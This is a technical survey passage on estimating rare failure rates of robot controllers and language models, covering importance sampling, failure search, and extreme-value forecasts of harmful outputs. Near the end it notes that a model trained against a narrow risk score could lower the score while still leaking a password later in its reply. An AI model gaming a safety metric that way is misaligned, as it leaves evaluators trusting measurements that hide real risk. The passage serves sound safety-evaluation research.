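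More recently, He, Tian and colleagues (2026) combined importance sampling with training in *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*. They use a network's risk scores to decide where to collect training data, and use importance weights in some of their tests. One of their controllers, for a simulated four-legged Go2 robot, started with a failure rate of about 3.6 in 10,000. Estimating this rate with a standard error of 10% of its value would take about 280,000 ordinary episodes.

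The Go2 tests can change the terrain at every step, and an episode's weight is the product of the weights of its steps, so small differences compound. A hundred steps with a weight of 1.1 each would give the episode a weight of about 14,000.

He and colleagues also tested a real robot arm that picks up a banana, with 50 weighted trials per controller. They estimated failure rates of 3.7% for their method and 8.5% for a comparison method, but cautioned that the estimates are imprecise. The effective sample size of the weights, (Σw)²/Σw², was only 12.44, so at least one trial must have carried at least 8% (1/12.44) of the total weight. A failure in that trial alone would have added at least about 8 percentage points to an estimate, more than the 4.8-point difference between the methods.

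Researchers can also use importance sampling to compare starting states. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) combines it with a search for unfamiliar failures to certify the failure probability of whole sets of starting states.

### Finding a failure is easier than measuring its rate

A failure search is designed to make the controller fail as quickly as possible. It proves that a failure can happen but doesn't measure how often it would happen in normal use. In the ice example, a search confined to ice would find a fall after five crossings on average, whether ice made up 1% of the robot's work or one crossing in a million.

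The savings are therefore much larger. Uesato and colleagues' search took a median of 33 episodes to make the humanoid fall, while ordinary testing took 110,000, about 3,100 times as many. For the car, ordinary testing took 198 times as many episodes as the search. The humanoid search took 6 minutes of computing time, plus 70 minutes to train the failure predictor, compared with 77 hours for ordinary testing.

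They also point out that if the failure probabilities are known, the fastest way to find a failure is to repeat the most dangerous starting condition. That would be useless for estimating the failure rate, which requires testing every condition in which failures occur. For estimation, it is best to test each condition with a frequency proportional to its ordinary frequency times the square root of its failure probability. The 12.5% in the ice table comes from this rule.

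A search that finds no failures is weak evidence that a controller is safe. Uesato and colleagues restarted controllers from every position that had caused a failure during training. This often took less effort than random testing, but one humanoid controller had learned to handle all of those positions and still fell from others.

A search is most useful for finding faults to repair, but an engineer also needs to estimate how often each fault occurs to decide which repairs matter most. O'Kelly and colleagues argue for importance sampling for this reason, since it produces dangerous traffic situations and ranks them by how likely they are in ordinary traffic.

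### Forecasting from the highest risk scores

If even the hardest tests produce no failures, an engineer may still be able to measure how close each episode came to failing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses this idea to forecast the worst case among far more inputs than it tests. Each query to a language model has a measurable probability p of producing a harmful answer, even if every sampled answer was harmless.

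One method converts each probability p to a score, −ln(−ln p), and takes the ten highest scores. It then fits a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of queries that score higher, and extends the line to rarer queries. This is a generalized Pareto fit to the scores with the shape parameter fixed at zero.

Suppose one query in 100 scores above −2.0 and one in 1,000 scores above −1.5. The line then predicts that one in 10,000 scores above −1.0 and one in 100,000 above −0.5. These four scores correspond to probabilities of 0.06%, 1.1%, 6.6% and 19%. After testing 1,000 queries, the engineer would therefore expect the riskiest of 100,000 queries to produce a harmful answer about a fifth of the time.

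Jones and colleagues used 100, 500 or 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability that a model would give a specific piece of dangerous chemical or biological information, then checked the forecasts on 10,000 to 90,000 other queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50), so some must have been very far off. A log-normal curve fitted to all the scores had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude, and its forecasts were too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the line.

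The forecasts were better with more data. Forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 were within a factor of ten 86% of the time. But all the queries in each test came from one distribution, so the results don't show how well the method works when users change their behaviour.

Computing p requires many samples for each query when the harmful answer can take many forms. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) therefore combines a more efficient estimate of each query's risk with extreme-value forecasts for unseen queries.

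### Training a controller so that the forecast is accurate

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, analyse the errors in these forecasts. Fitting a line to a few extreme scores introduces noise, which usually makes the forecast too high. A tail that bends away from the line can make the forecast too high or too low. The most dangerous error occurs when the small test set contains no examples of a rare, high-risk kind of input. The line then describes only the common inputs, and the forecast can be far too low. On real prompts marked as toxic, scored by the chance that the response begins with an offensive word, the forecast was too low for all eleven language models they tested.

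To fix this, they change the model instead of the forecasting method. During fine-tuning, they repeatedly split a large set of tasks into a small "fit" set and a large "deployment" set. They forecast the highest deployment scores from the fit set and adjust the model to reduce the forecast's squared error.

One experiment used a learned controller that moves through a grid to a goal. About 0.15% of the layouts contained many traps, and the rest contained none. The risk score was the controller's expected regret, the amount by which its expected return fell short of the best possible. About 86% of the 96-layout fit sets contained no trap layout, while a deployment set of 1,920 layouts almost always contained at least one.

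| Method | Reduction in squared forecast error | The same, with a correction fitted to past forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | – | 6-fold |
| Training for higher return | 15-fold | 26-fold |
| Training for an accurate forecast | 14-fold | 52-fold |

Without the correction, the new method forecast no better than ordinary further training, so its forecasting advantage in this experiment depends on combining it with the correction. The new method also reduced the worst regret in the deployment set by a factor of 3.5, compared with 2.6 for ordinary further training. In a second experiment, where language models had to keep a password secret from users who tried to extract it, the new method reduced the squared error about 60-fold, while the alternatives reduced it less than 6-fold.

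An accurate forecast doesn't make a controller safe. A controller that fails in every episode is perfectly predictable, and training could improve the forecast by making common inputs as risky as the rare ones. Schwarzer and Niekum saw something similar in the password experiment when they removed their safeguard and kept the split between the two sets fixed. The squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of leaking the password rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5.

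Schwarzer and Niekum's safeguard ignores any training signal that would raise the risk score it applies to. All the scores depend on the same network, so an update that lowers one can still raise others. For this reason, Schwarzer and Niekum measure the risk itself after training as well as the forecast error. A model might also learn to lower its score without becoming safer. For example, the password score covered only the first word fragment of a reply, so the model could have leaked the password later in the reply. They sampled 8,064 longer replies from a larger model and found 388 leaks before training and none after.

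Fine-tuning also produces a new controller, so an engineer can't reuse failure rates measured on the old one. It is most worthwhile when the engineer will need many later forecasts from small tests, because it requires risk scores for deployment-sized sets of tasks. Schwarzer and Niekum tested the forecast only on new tasks of the kinds used in training, so their results don't show that it would remain accurate if the robot met a hazard absent from both the training and test tasks.
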